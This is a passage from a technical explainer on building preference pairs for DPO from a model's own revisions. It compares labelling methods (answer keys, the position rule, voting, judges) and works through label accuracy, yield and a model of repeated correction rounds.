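# Quality versus quantity in self-generated preference pairs

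## Preference pairs from a model's own corrections

A preference pair consists of two answers to the same question, one marked as better (the chosen answer) and one marked as worse (the rejected answer). Developers train language models on large sets of these pairs so that the models favour answers like the chosen ones. Originally, people marked the answers. A model can also make pairs by itself by answering a question, revising its answer, and treating the revision as the better of the two. This costs little, but revision sometimes makes an answer worse, and the pair then trains the model to favour the worse answer.

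He, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correction is More than Refinement*, give an example of each outcome, both from InternLM-XComposer-2-7B, a small open model that takes pictures as well as text. One question asked how many chairs a picture contained. The model counted two blue chairs and answered "Two". A follow-up prompt told it to review its answer and look for details it had missed, and the model now reported three chairs, two blue and one white. Three is correct, so the pair has "Three" as chosen and "Two" as rejected, which is what a developer would want. (Even this pair is not quite clean. The model still had the colours wrong, so the chosen answer carries a false description along with the right count.)

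The other question asked for the shape of the object that was the same colour as a large shiny thing. The model correctly picked the cylinder, though its reasoning was muddled. After the same follow-up prompt, it switched to the sphere, which was wrong.

He and colleagues had the answer key, so they could store the cylinder as the chosen answer. A developer without a key needs another way to decide, and the simplest is the position rule, which treats the later answer as the better one without checking. This rule labels the chair pair correctly but reverses the shape pair, making "sphere" the chosen answer. Ding and Zhang (2025) argue for relying on position in *Sherlock*, writing that "the inherent ordering acts as implicit supervision". In one version of their method in *ARIES*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) always reject the first answer and choose the last revision, although they grant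 that not every revision improves the answer.

### Why developers use them, and where the idea came from

Researchers train models on their own preference labels to reduce the cost of collecting human ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method when this work began, typically needs tens of thousands of human comparisons, according to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). In *Spread Preference Annotation* (2025), Kim, Lee and colleagues started with 2,000 labelled comparisons, 3.3% of a public dataset, and had the model label its own answers to new prompts. Its win rate, corrected for answer length, rose from 7.58% to 15.39% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following with GPT-4 as judge. They also warned that a model's labels introduce noise, a risk they thought earlier work had not explored.

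Researchers had models revise their own work before they began pairing drafts with revisions as preference data. Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, had a model criticise its harmful answers against a short list of written principles and then rewrite them. They trained the model to imitate the final rewrites. In a separate stage, a model compared pairs of new answers, rather than drafts with their revisions, and its choices served as preference labels.

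A few months later, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, turned revision into a general prompting method in which one model writes an answer, critiques it and rewrites it, without any training. The gains varied widely by task. GPT-4's preference score for dialogue responses rose from 25.4 to 74.6, while its accuracy on mathematical word problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues traced the small gain in mathematics to the feedback step, where ChatGPT reported nothing wrong with its own solution in 94% of cases.

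Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that revision could make a model's answers worse. Without outside feedback, GPT-3.5's accuracy on a commonsense test fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one revision. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy fell only from 75.9% to 74.7% after two revisions, but the model still turned right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse. When Huang and colleagues used the answer key to stop the model from changing answers that were already right, the mathematics score rose to 84.3%. The model could therefore correct some of its errors, but it could not tell which answers needed correcting, an ability the position rule depends on. These figures are for models from 2023 and do not set a limit on later ones.

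In self-rewarding training, a model judges its own answers. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write four answers to each prompt and score each one out of five. They paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, discarded pairs with equal scores, and trained the model on the rest. After two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 9.94% to 20.44%, but its mathematics and logical reasoning had not improved. To address this, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual reasoning steps. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, replace the model's judgement with a vote among its own answers. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes another follow-up that trains the judge as well as the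 answerer, because a judge that stays the same stops giving useful feedback.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of a simplified version of self-rewarding, in which an answer's reward is the log-probability that the current model gives it. Each pass shifts probability toward answers the model already gave high probability. This helps where likely answers tend to be right, but the reward also favours a likely wrong answer over a less likely correct one.

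### The DPO loss

Most of these methods train on their pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues developed DPO for human comparisons in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Before DPO, developers usually started by fitting a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, to the comparisons. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model toward high scores, with a penalty that kept it close to its starting point.

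Rafailov and colleagues saw that the second stage has a solution one can write down. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to question $x$, the best model under the penalty is

$$\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

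$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But in the Bradley–Terry model, a common model of how people compare things, the probability that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers and cancels. The separate reward model is then unnecessary, and what remains is a loss that needs only the pairs and two sets of probabilities:

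$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

- $x$ is the question, $y_w$ the chosen answer (the "winner") and $y_l$ the rejected one (the "loser"). $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$.
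- $\pi_\theta$, the policy, is the model in training, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$. Training changes its weights, $\theta$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the reference model, is a frozen copy, usually of the model as it stood before this training began.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the loss ties the policy to the reference model. Yuan and colleagues used 0.1 and Prasad and colleagues 0.5.
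- $\sigma$, the sigmoid, is the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$. It turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with zero becoming one half.

The quantity $m$ inside the sigmoid is the DPO margin, which measures how much more the policy favours the chosen answer over the rejected one than the reference model does, scaled by $\beta$. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the margin is 0, the sigmoid gives 0.5 and the loss for each pair is 0.693. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. This quadruples the ratio of the two probabilities, so the margin becomes 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.139, the sigmoid gives 0.535, and the loss drops to 0.626. The loss depends only on the relative change, so it would drop just as far if both answers became less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability fell by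 a factor four times as large as the chosen answer's.

The formula has no term for whether the label is correct. If the position rule reverses the labels for the shape question, "sphere" becomes $y_w$, and the loss falls as the model comes to favour the wrong shape.

### Correction rounds and retraining cycles

Researchers use "iteration" for two processes. In a correction round, the model revises its previous answer while its weights stay fixed, so more rounds give more answers to each question from the same model. In a retraining cycle, the developer generates a set of pairs, trains the model on them, and starts again with the updated model. An error from one cycle can therefore affect the data for the next.

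| Work | Correction rounds | Retraining cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues | up to 4 ("iterations") | none |
| Huang and colleagues | up to 2 ("rounds") | none |
| Yuan and colleagues | none | 2, after a supervised stage that they count as the first "iteration" |
| Kim and colleagues | none | 3 ("iterations", also "rounds") |
| Ding and Zhang | 3 ("rounds") | 2 ("iterations") |

Ding and Zhang's design combines quantity with a filter for quality. In each retraining cycle, they draw 5,000 questions without answers, and the model answers each one and revises its answer three times. They keep a question only if all three revisions reach the same result, then train on the remaining pairs. They repeat the procedure once with the new model.

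### Counting pairs and errors

In a toy example, a developer asks a model 20 questions and runs one correction round on each. In ten cases the revision repeats the draft word for word, so there is nothing to compare. The other ten give pairs, which the developer labels by the position rule.

| Draft | Revision | Number of pairs | Kind of pair | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | 4 | decisive | correct |
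| right | wrong | 1 | decisive | backwards |
| right | right | 3 | tie | no right order |
| wrong | wrong | 2 | tie | no right order |

The yield is the number of usable pairs per question, here 10 pairs from 20 questions, or 0.5. A decisive pair has one right and one wrong answer, and a tie has two right or two wrong answers. A developer with an answer key could drop the ties, which would cut the yield to 0.25. When He and colleagues did this, they obtained between 738 and 4,797 pairs from 26,981 questions, depending on the model, a yield of roughly 0.03 to 0.18. The equal-score pairs that Yuan and colleagues discarded are a looser kind of tie, since the model can give equal scores to answers that are not equally good.

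Label accuracy is the share of decisive pairs in which the chosen answer is actually better, here 4 out of 5, or 80%. The flip rate is the remaining 20%. Both terms are easiest to apply where answers are clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics and multiple-choice questions. For open-ended instructions, the nearest equivalent is agreement with human rankings, which Yuan and colleagues measured for their model's judgements.

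The accuracy margin, which Prasad and colleagues report for their datasets, is the accuracy of the chosen answers minus the accuracy of the rejected ones. It is unrelated to the DPO margin, which describes the state of a model in training. In the toy set, seven of the ten chosen answers are right and four of the ten rejected ones are, so the accuracy margin is 30 percentage points. In general, it equals the decisive share multiplied by one minus twice the flip rate, here 0.5 × (1 − 0.4). Different combinations of decisive share and flip rate can therefore give the same margin. Three correct labels and seven ties would also give 30 points, with a flip rate of zero, and so would six correct labels, three backwards ones and a tie, with a flip rate of a third.

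When a developer applies the position rule to every question, the accuracy margin is the accuracy of the revisions minus the accuracy of the drafts. Studies of self-correction report that difference, so their results show what the rule would have produced. In *Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompted a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model to revise its answers to 500 competition problems. Revision fixed 1.4% of the answers and made 15.4% wrong that had been right. The position rule would have produced a label accuracy of about 8% and a margin of minus 14 points, so reversing every label would have been far better.

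Xiong and colleagues then used an answer key to train the same model to judge its draft first and revise only when it found a fault. After this training, revision fixed 5.0% of drafts and spoiled 0.4%, which corresponds to a label accuracy of about 93%. The rule's accuracy therefore depends on how well the model revises, which can differ greatly between two versions of one model. Ding and Zhang also teach their model to revise before collecting any pairs, as do Zeng and colleagues.

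### The trade-off

Suppose the developer in the toy example runs a second correction round and adds five more decisive pairs to the original four correct and one backwards. If only two of the new labels are correct, the enlarged set has six correct labels and four backwards ones. The extra round has probably done harm, because although the set has doubled in size, its flip rate has risen from 20% to 40% and its surplus of correct over backwards labels has shrunk from three to two.

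If three of the new labels are correct, the surplus grows to four while the flip rate rises to 30%. This case is harder to call because the surplus, which favours the larger set, doesn't measure how strongly each backwards pair affects training or how much the new pairs add to what the old ones already taught. Extra pairs help only if their labels are reliable enough, and being right more than half the time may not be enough. Stricter selection can raise label accuracy but leave too few pairs to train on. Prasad and colleagues faced this choice when they decided how many of a model's answers had to agree before they would keep a pair. They used models with 8 billion parameters on mathematics and logic puzzles, and most of the direct evidence on the trade-off comes from similarly small open models on tasks with checkable answers.

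## How pairs are labelled and how many result

A developer can use four methods to decide which of two answers to a question to mark as chosen. The most reliable is to compare both with a known answer. Without one, the developer can apply the position rule, choose the answer the model reaches most often, or ask a judge, which may be the same model or a separate one. Each method leads to different labelling errors and discards different pairs, so the choice of method affects both how accurate the labels are and how many pairs are left.

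### Known answers

With an answer key, a developer can use only questions that someone has already answered and whose answers a program can compare. Self-Correction Learning, a method by He and colleagues for models that process images, works within these limits. The researchers gave each model 26,981 multiple-choice questions from six public datasets. The model answered every question, then revised its answer once after the same follow-up prompt as in the chair example. The researchers had chosen that prompt because it worked best overall of the four they tested.

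He and colleagues checked each draft and its revision against the answer key and dropped pairs in which both were right or both were wrong. In the remaining pairs, they marked the right answer as chosen, whether it was the draft or the revision. With a key, a revision that spoils a right answer is as useful as one that corrects a wrong answer, since either gives a correctly labelled pair.

| Model | Pairs | Share of the 26,981 questions |
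|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-V1.5-7B | 4,797 | 17.8% |
| InternLM-XComposer-2-7B | 2,361 | 8.8% |
| MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5 | 1,853 | 6.9% |
| LLaVA-V1.5-13B | 738 | 2.7% |

They trained each model on its own pairs with DPO, then tested its first answers, without revision, on eight benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 3.1 percentage points in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was LLaVA-V1.5-13B on SEEDBench, where it fell by 0.8 points. DPO also beat ordinary fine-tuning on only the chosen answers in 28 of the 32 cases, which suggests that the rejected answers were useful too. Many of these differences are small, and chance could account for some of them.

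He and colleagues also tested whether more pairs would help. They split LLaVA-V1.5-7B's 4,797 pairs into random fifths and trained on one fifth, then two, and so on. Accuracy on SEEDBench went from 66.4% with a fifth of the pairs to 68.6% with all of them, and on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, from 52.8% to 55.3%. They describe the improvement as consistent, although both series have a dip in the middle. (The SEEDBench dip, from 67.8% to 66.6%, is about six questions out of 500.)

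This result is consistent with the trade-off between quantity and quality. He and colleagues had checked every label against the key, so a random fifth of the pairs was about as accurate as the full set. Their test therefore changed the number of pairs but not the label accuracy. A developer without a key who adds pairs by revising more, or by filtering less, usually changes the accuracy too.

Some noise remains in the labels even with an answer key, because the key covers only the final answer. He and colleagues found that some apparently successful corrections were lucky guesses or rested on bad reasoning. When asked whether a railway platform was crowded, one model changed its answer from yes to no on the basis of a "Do not board" sign. The new answer was right, but the sign has little to do with how crowded the platform was. Another model correctly identified the solution with more purple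 particles, but confused the particles' size with their number.

Multiple-choice questions make such luck common. If a question has two options, a model that switches from a wrong answer must switch to the right one, whatever its reasons. With four options, a model that picks at random from the other three will be right a third of the time. These pairs count as correctly labelled, but DPO trains on the whole text of the chosen answer, including the faulty reasoning. *Q-Reflector* (2026), which also labels pairs by whether the final verdict is right, warns that a correct verdict doesn't guarantee a correct explanation.

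The damage probably depends on the kind of error. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) distinguishes four kinds in a small model's mathematics: errors that don't affect the result, unproven assumptions that happen to hold, numerical coincidences, and "miracle steps", where the right expression appears with no valid derivation. An error that doesn't affect the result may be fairly harmless. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 pieces of reasoning that contained an error but ended in the right answer, and finds only two without a valid argument for that answer. In the other 22, the error was in a side claim or an exploratory branch, the model repaired it, or it was a calculation slip that didn't change the conclusion. Twenty-four cases are too few to give a rate for other models or tasks.

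### The position rule

The position rule needs only the order of the answers, so a developer can apply it to any question. A full breakdown of outcomes from He and colleagues, covering two models on 500 school science questions from the ScienceQA dataset, lets us work out how the rule would have done.

Both models made more harmful revisions than helpful ones. MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5 corrected 7.6% of its answers and changed 10.0% from right to wrong, so the rule would have reversed 50 of its 88 decisive pairs, for a label accuracy of 43%. InternLM-XComposer-2-7B corrected 2.2% and changed 17.8% from right to wrong, so the rule would have reversed 89 of its 100 decisive pairs, for a label accuracy of 11%. A model that started from the same accuracy and switched at random among three or four options would also give a label accuracy of about 11%.

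Random switching does so badly because most of the drafts were right to begin with, which leaves more answers to spoil than to fix. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, describes this base-rate effect in a study of 29 open models. Let $a$ be the share of drafts that are right, $R$ the share of wrong drafts that revision fixes, and $H$ the share of right drafts that it spoils. Helpful revisions then make up $(1-a)R$ of all questions and harmful ones $aH$, so the label accuracy of the position rule is

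$$\frac{(1-a)R}{(1-a)R + aH}.$$

This exceeds one half only when $R/H$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$. If half the drafts are right, the model has to fix wrong drafts at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. If 90% are right, it has to fix wrong drafts at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

Two of Zhang's results show how much this matters. Llama-3.1-8B, on grade-school mathematics, and Llama-3.1-70B, on yes/no questions about a passage, each corrected 35.0% of their wrong drafts. The larger model made 5.4% of its right drafts wrong, compared with 19.1% for the smaller model. Yet the position rule would have labelled 90% of the smaller model's decisive pairs correctly and only 43% of the larger model's. This is because 17% of the smaller model's drafts were right to begin with, compared with 89% of the larger model's. Zhang counted missing or unreadable answers as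 wrong, so some of the smaller model's apparent corrections may only have fixed the answer's format.

The accuracy of the labels also depends on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five recent models revise their answers to several kinds of problem. One was SAT, which asks for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. These values can be hard to find but are easy to check, and the models almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. The position rule would have labelled 94% to 100% of the decisive pairs correctly, depending on the model. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it would have labelled only 47% to 68% correctly.

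| Model | Task | Drafts right | Decisive pairs per 100 questions | Label accuracy of the position rule | Counts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | grade-school mathematics | 17% | 32 | 90% | Zhang |
| Llama-3.1-70B | yes/no reading questions | 89% | 9 | 43% | Zhang |
| MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5 | ScienceQA | 75% | 18 | 43% | He and colleagues |
| InternLM-XComposer-2-7B | ScienceQA | 78% | 20 | 11% | He and colleagues |
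| Claude Haiku 4.5 | SAT | 76% | 18 | 100% | Stav and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | BBEH, multiple choice | 35% | 26 | 49% | Stav and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SAT | 97% | 3 | 100% | Stav and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | BBEH, multiple choice | 84% | 7 | 58% | Stav and colleagues |

Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of Zhang's 82 combinations of model and task. In each of those 39, the position rule would have labelled most decisive pairs backwards. A developer needs at least a small set of questions with known answers to tell whether revision lowers accuracy.

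Pressing the model to change its mind is also an unsafe way to get more pairs. Zhang gave 11 models five revision prompts for the same yes/no drafts, ranging from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to switch. On average, every prompt lowered accuracy, and the more forceful instructions to switch added more harmful changes than helpful ones. With an answer key, those changes would have provided extra pairs, but the position rule would have mislabelled most of them.

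Developers can make the rule safer by having a stronger model write the revision. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) uses GPT-4 Turbo to revise answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then pairs each revision, as the chosen answer, with the rejected original. The revisions keep most of the original wording, so the two answers differ mainly in what the stronger model improved. But the chosen answers no longer come from the model being trained, and the developer has to pay for a better model.

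### Agreement among answers

Agreement labelling uses a vote instead of an answer key. Prasad and colleagues sampled eight answers to each mathematics problem and 16 to each logic puzzle, then counted how often each final result appeared. They marked an answer with the most common result as chosen and one with the least common result as rejected, but only if the most common result had enough votes. They reasoned that a model's mistakes are often random, so wrong answers are unlikely to coincide.

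Choosing the most common answer works less well when a model makes the same mistake repeatedly. If it misreads a problem in five attempts out of eight and solves it correctly once, the misreading becomes the chosen answer and the correct solution may be the rejected one. The method also needs answers that can be matched exactly, which rules out most open-ended writing.

Prasad and colleagues used agreement to label about 5,300 pairs from roughly 6,700 grade-school mathematics training problems in the first retraining cycle. A comparison method with an answer key produced about 4,400, because it could use a problem only if the model had produced both a right and a wrong answer. Many of the extra pairs labelled by agreement probably contained two wrong answers.

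Voting is most informative when the attempts are independent. Successive revisions are not independent, because the model sees its previous answer each time, so they may agree only because the model kept repeating itself. Any filter that relies on agreement between correction rounds has this weakness, including Ding and Zhang's.

### A judge or a reward model

A judge or a reward model can label answers that have no exact result to match, such as advice or summaries. The judge may be the model being trained, as in self-rewarding training, or a larger model.

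Judges are sensitive to the order of the answers. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (Bao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used Llama 2 chat models of three sizes as judges. On questions about helpfulness, the rate of bias towards the answer listed first was 82.3% for the 7-billion-parameter judge and 37.3% for the 70-billion-parameter one. If a developer always listed the draft before the revision, this bias would systematically favour drafts.

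Bao and colleagues reduced the bias by having the judge write its own answer first and use it as a reference, which lowered the rates to 63.7% and 27.2%. They also repeated each comparison with the answers in both orders, took a majority vote, and dropped pairs where the vote was nearly tied. These precautions required more computation and left fewer pairs. Even before the vote, they discarded about a fifth of the smallest judge's verdicts on helpfulness as unreadable.

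They assessed label accuracy only indirectly, by training reward models on the labels and comparing the models' choices with human choices. The reward model agreed with people 78.2% of the time when trained on labels from the 13-billion-parameter judge, and 82.2% of the time when trained on labels from the 70-billion-parameter judge.

A judge that shares the answering model's weaknesses can fail much more badly. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on grade-school mathematics with reasoning suppressed, using the model's own verdicts as the reward. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. A developer using a judge this lenient would also lose many decisive pairs, because the judge would often pass both the right and the wrong answer.

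Zhou found a remedy similar to Bao and colleagues'. The judge still passed 71.9% of wrong answers when the prompt asked it to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before giving a verdict, even though it could see the candidate answer throughout. This is promising for questions with a single result, where the judge can compare its answer with the candidate's. Bao and colleagues' smaller gains suggest that the step helps less with open-ended questions, although their judges were also much older models.

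Prasad and colleagues made a rare comparison of labelling methods on the same task. They trained Llama-3 8B, which began with 41.2% accuracy on grade-school mathematics, for one cycle with each kind of label. Accuracy rose to 48.7% with labels from a reward model, 61.0% with agreement and 61.4% with known answers. Agreement nearly matched known answers, but that method also gave more weight in training to pairs with a clearer vote, so the labels may not account for the whole gain. The reward model's labels produced the smallest gain even though its training had included problems from the same dataset.

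### Why stronger models yield fewer pairs

In Zhang's notation, the share of questions that give a decisive pair is $(1-a)R + aH$. The first term shrinks as a model improves, because there are fewer wrong drafts to fix. The second term can offset this only if the model readily abandons right answers, which stronger models often don't do. He et al. also noticed that more advanced models tend to give fewer pairs.

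Stav and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On SAT and both parts of BBEH, their strongest model, Gemini 3 Pro, changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse on only 2% to 7% of questions. The other four models did so on 10% to 35%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, they used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only 34% of its drafts were right, and it made such changes on 20% of questions, in line with the other models. Harder questions can therefore bring the number of pairs back up, but the position rule would have labelled only 53% of the pairs from this exam correctly.

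A stronger model's remaining errors may also be harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) had three models solve 500 mathematics problems and then correct their wrong solutions. DeepSeek solved 94% of the problems and fixed 5 of its 30 errors (16.7%). GPT-3.5 solved 66% and fixed 26.8% of its errors, and Claude 3 Haiku solved 70% and fixed 29.1%. Li suggests that strong models make fewer arithmetic slips and that a larger share of their errors comes from misunderstanding the problem.

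The evidence for this is weak. Five corrections out of 30 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 35%, and Li relied on the models to classify their own errors. Zhang's counts also include a counterexample from grade-school mathematics, where a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got 80% of its drafts right and fixed 48% of its errors. Llama-3.1-8B got far fewer drafts right and fixed a smaller share of its errors. The simpler explanation, that strong models have fewer errors to fix, is better supported.

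Accuracy doesn't fully explain the number of pairs, however. He and colleagues got the fewest pairs from LLaVA-V1.5-13B, but they got two and a half times as many from MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5, which was more accurate on seven of the eight benchmarks. The 13-billion-parameter model must have changed its answers less often. They got the most pairs from LLaVA-V1.5-7B, but revision lowered its accuracy on all six benchmarks where they measured the effect, including a fall from 65.6% to 42.4% on SEEDBench. The position rule would therefore probably have labelled most of that model's pairs backwards.

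In open-ended tasks, too, a model can produce many revisions without improving. Stav and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 play Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words. When asked to reconsider, the model changed its clue in about 99% of turns, but its average score fell slightly. A developer who paired each original clue with its revision would have had a pair from almost every turn, but little reason to label the revision as the better clue.

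### When corrections are scarce

Some recent models hardly change their answers. In *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length about pictures. They added the word "Wait" after its answer to prompt a second look. This turned a wrong answer into a right one in 0.3% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 0.2%. Even when they trained a model with a prompt that encouraged correction, successful corrections stayed below 1%, and in most cases the model kept its first answer.

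At the rates measured with "Wait", He and colleagues' 26,981 questions would have given only about 135 decisive pairs. He and colleagues used a separate follow-up prompt, so the procedures differ, but the result suggests that revision alone may be a poor source of pairs for models that already check their work as they reason.

Ding and colleagues addressed the shortage by recombining answers. The model makes eight attempts at a question, each with an answer before and after a correction marker. Matching every earlier answer with every later one gives 64 combinations, and if some attempts succeeded and others failed, many of these go from wrong to right. They used the combinations for reinforcement learning, but the same idea works for preference pairs because separate attempts at a question often produce different answers even when revisions don't. *Q-Reflector* samples five answers to each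 of 880 inputs and matches right ones with wrong ones, taking up to two pairs per input. This gives 559 pairs, or 0.64 per input.

*Self-Evolved Preference Optimization for Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in Small Language Models* (Singh, Chakraborty and Nambi, 2025) combined pairs from several sources and counted how many came from each. Its main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved problems one step at a time. It proposed five versions of each step, and a process reward model, which scores individual steps of reasoning, picked the best and the worst. The high-scoring steps formed one solution and the low-scoring steps formed another. The two made a usable pair when only the high-scoring solution reached the known answer.

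| Stage | Pairs | Pairs per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 3,238 | 17.4 |
| Correction | 1,932 | 10.4 |
| Errors from a smaller model | 4,665 | 25.0 |
| Total, from 18,644 questions | 9,835 | 52.8 |

In the correction stage, the model received a failed solution and a prompt saying that the solution might contain an error, then repeated the search. Each pair from this stage contrasts a good correction with a bad one, whereas He and colleagues contrasted a draft with its revision. Correction supplied only a fifth of the final dataset.

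The largest source of pairs was a weaker model. For 68% of problems, both of the main model's solutions were right, which left nothing to reject. Singh and colleagues gave these problems to a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, and its mistakes became the rejected answers in nearly half of all pairs. This produced more pairs without making the labels less accurate, because solutions could still be checked against the known answers. But such pairs teach the main model to avoid another model's mistakes, which may differ from its own.

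Training on all the pairs raised the main model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, from 53.8% to 63.2%. Training on only the correction pairs and their accompanying smaller-model pairs raised it to 58.4%, compared with 62.2% for the equivalent set from the generation stage. On problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, the correction set did better, at 33.7% against 26.5%. The correction stage produced fewer pairs, so these results can't separate the value of a correction pair from the effect of having fewer of them.

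## How the share of correct labels changes from round to round

One correction round gives at most one pair per question. To get more pairs, a developer can have the model revise its revision, adding another answer each round. The new pairs will usually differ from the first ones in label accuracy, even if the model revises just as well as before, because each round changes how many right answers the model can still spoil and how many wrong ones it can still fix. A short calculation shows this effect when the developer labels pairs by the position rule.

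### A two-state model of revision

The calculation treats each answer as either right or wrong. In each round, a wrong answer becomes right with probability $c$ and a right answer becomes wrong with probability $d$. These are the single-round rates $R$ and $H$ from earlier, now assumed to be the same in every round and for every question, regardless of what the model answered before.

Let $a_t$ be the accuracy after $t$ rounds, with $a_0$ the accuracy of the drafts. The right answers after a round are the earlier right answers that survived plus the wrong ones that the model fixed:

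$$a_t = (1-d)\,a_{t-1} + c\,(1-a_{t-1}) = c + (1-c-d)\,a_{t-1}.$$

Accuracy stops changing when the model fixes as many answers as it spoils, which happens at

$$a^* = \frac{c}{c+d}.$$

Subtracting $a^*$ from both sides of the recursion shows that each round multiplies the remaining gap by $1-c-d$, so

$$a_t = a^* + (1-c-d)^t\,(a_0 - a^*).$$

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this formula and pointed out that the limit doesn't depend on the starting accuracy. A model that starts below the limit improves with revision, and one that starts above it gets worse, even if the two have the same rates.

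Whether revision raises or lowers accuracy depends partly on how accurate the model is to begin with. Xiong and colleagues had Llama-3-8B revise its answers to grade-school problems and to harder competition problems. On both sets, it changed about 36% of its right answers to wrong ones. It corrected 20% of its wrong answers on the grade-school problems and only 11% on the competition problems, yet its accuracy fell from 64.0% to 48.1% on the grade-school set and rose from 20.7% to 22.0% on the competition set. If these rates held over repeated rounds, accuracy would approach about 35% on the first set and 23% on the second. The model started far above the first limit and slightly below the second.

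As accuracy rises, revision needs a higher ratio of $c$ to $d$ to avoid lowering it, so each round that improves accuracy makes further improvement harder.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer asks 1,000 questions and the model initially gets 40% of them right. In each round, the model corrects 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones, so its accuracy approaches 75%. The developer pairs each answer with the one from the next round and marks the later answer as chosen. These figures are invented for illustration, and the table rounds them.

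| Round | Accuracy after the round | Fixed | Spoiled | Label accuracy of new pairs | Decisive pairs so far | Label accuracy so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0% | 180 | 40 | 82% | 220 | 82% |
| 2 | 62.4% | 138 | 54 | 72% | 412 | 77% |
| 3 | 67.4% | 113 | 62 | 64% | 587 | 73% |
| 4 | 70.5% | 98 | 67 | 59% | 752 | 70% |

The share of correct labels falls because each round leaves the model fewer wrong answers to fix and more right answers that it can make wrong. The model is no worse at revising in round 4 than in round 1. Near the limit, it has about 250 wrong answers and 750 right ones, and each round it fixes 75 wrong answers and makes 75 right ones wrong. The developer still gets 150 new decisive pairs from every round, but half of them are labeled backwards.

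This happens whatever the rates are. The surplus of correct over backwards labels in a round equals the change in accuracy multiplied by the number of questions, so if accuracy is flat, only half the new labels are correct. In the example, accuracy can rise from 40% to at most 75% on 1,000 questions, so the total surplus can never exceed 350, while the number of pairs grows without limit.

The table also leaves out ties, which a developer without an answer key would train on too. The first round could have as many as 780 ties, since 360 answers stay right and 420 stay wrong.

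### The effective number of pairs

Four rounds produce more than three times as many pairs as one round, but a smaller share of them is labelled correctly. One way to combine quantity and accuracy is to estimate how many perfectly labelled pairs would give an equally clear training signal.

Suppose a correctly labelled pair moves the model by an average amount $g$ in the right direction, and a backwards pair moves it by $g$ in the wrong direction. Individual pairs scatter around these averages with variance $s^2$, because each also teaches the model things peculiar to its own question and wording. With $N$ independent pairs and a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, the total movement averages $N(1-2\varepsilon)g$. Its variance is about $Ns^2$, provided that the scatter is large compared with $g$. Squaring the average and dividing by the variance gives a measure of how far the signal stands out from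 the noise:

$$\frac{N(1-2\varepsilon)^2 g^2}{s^2}.$$

For clean pairs, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the measure is simply their number times $g^2/s^2$. The noisy set is therefore worth

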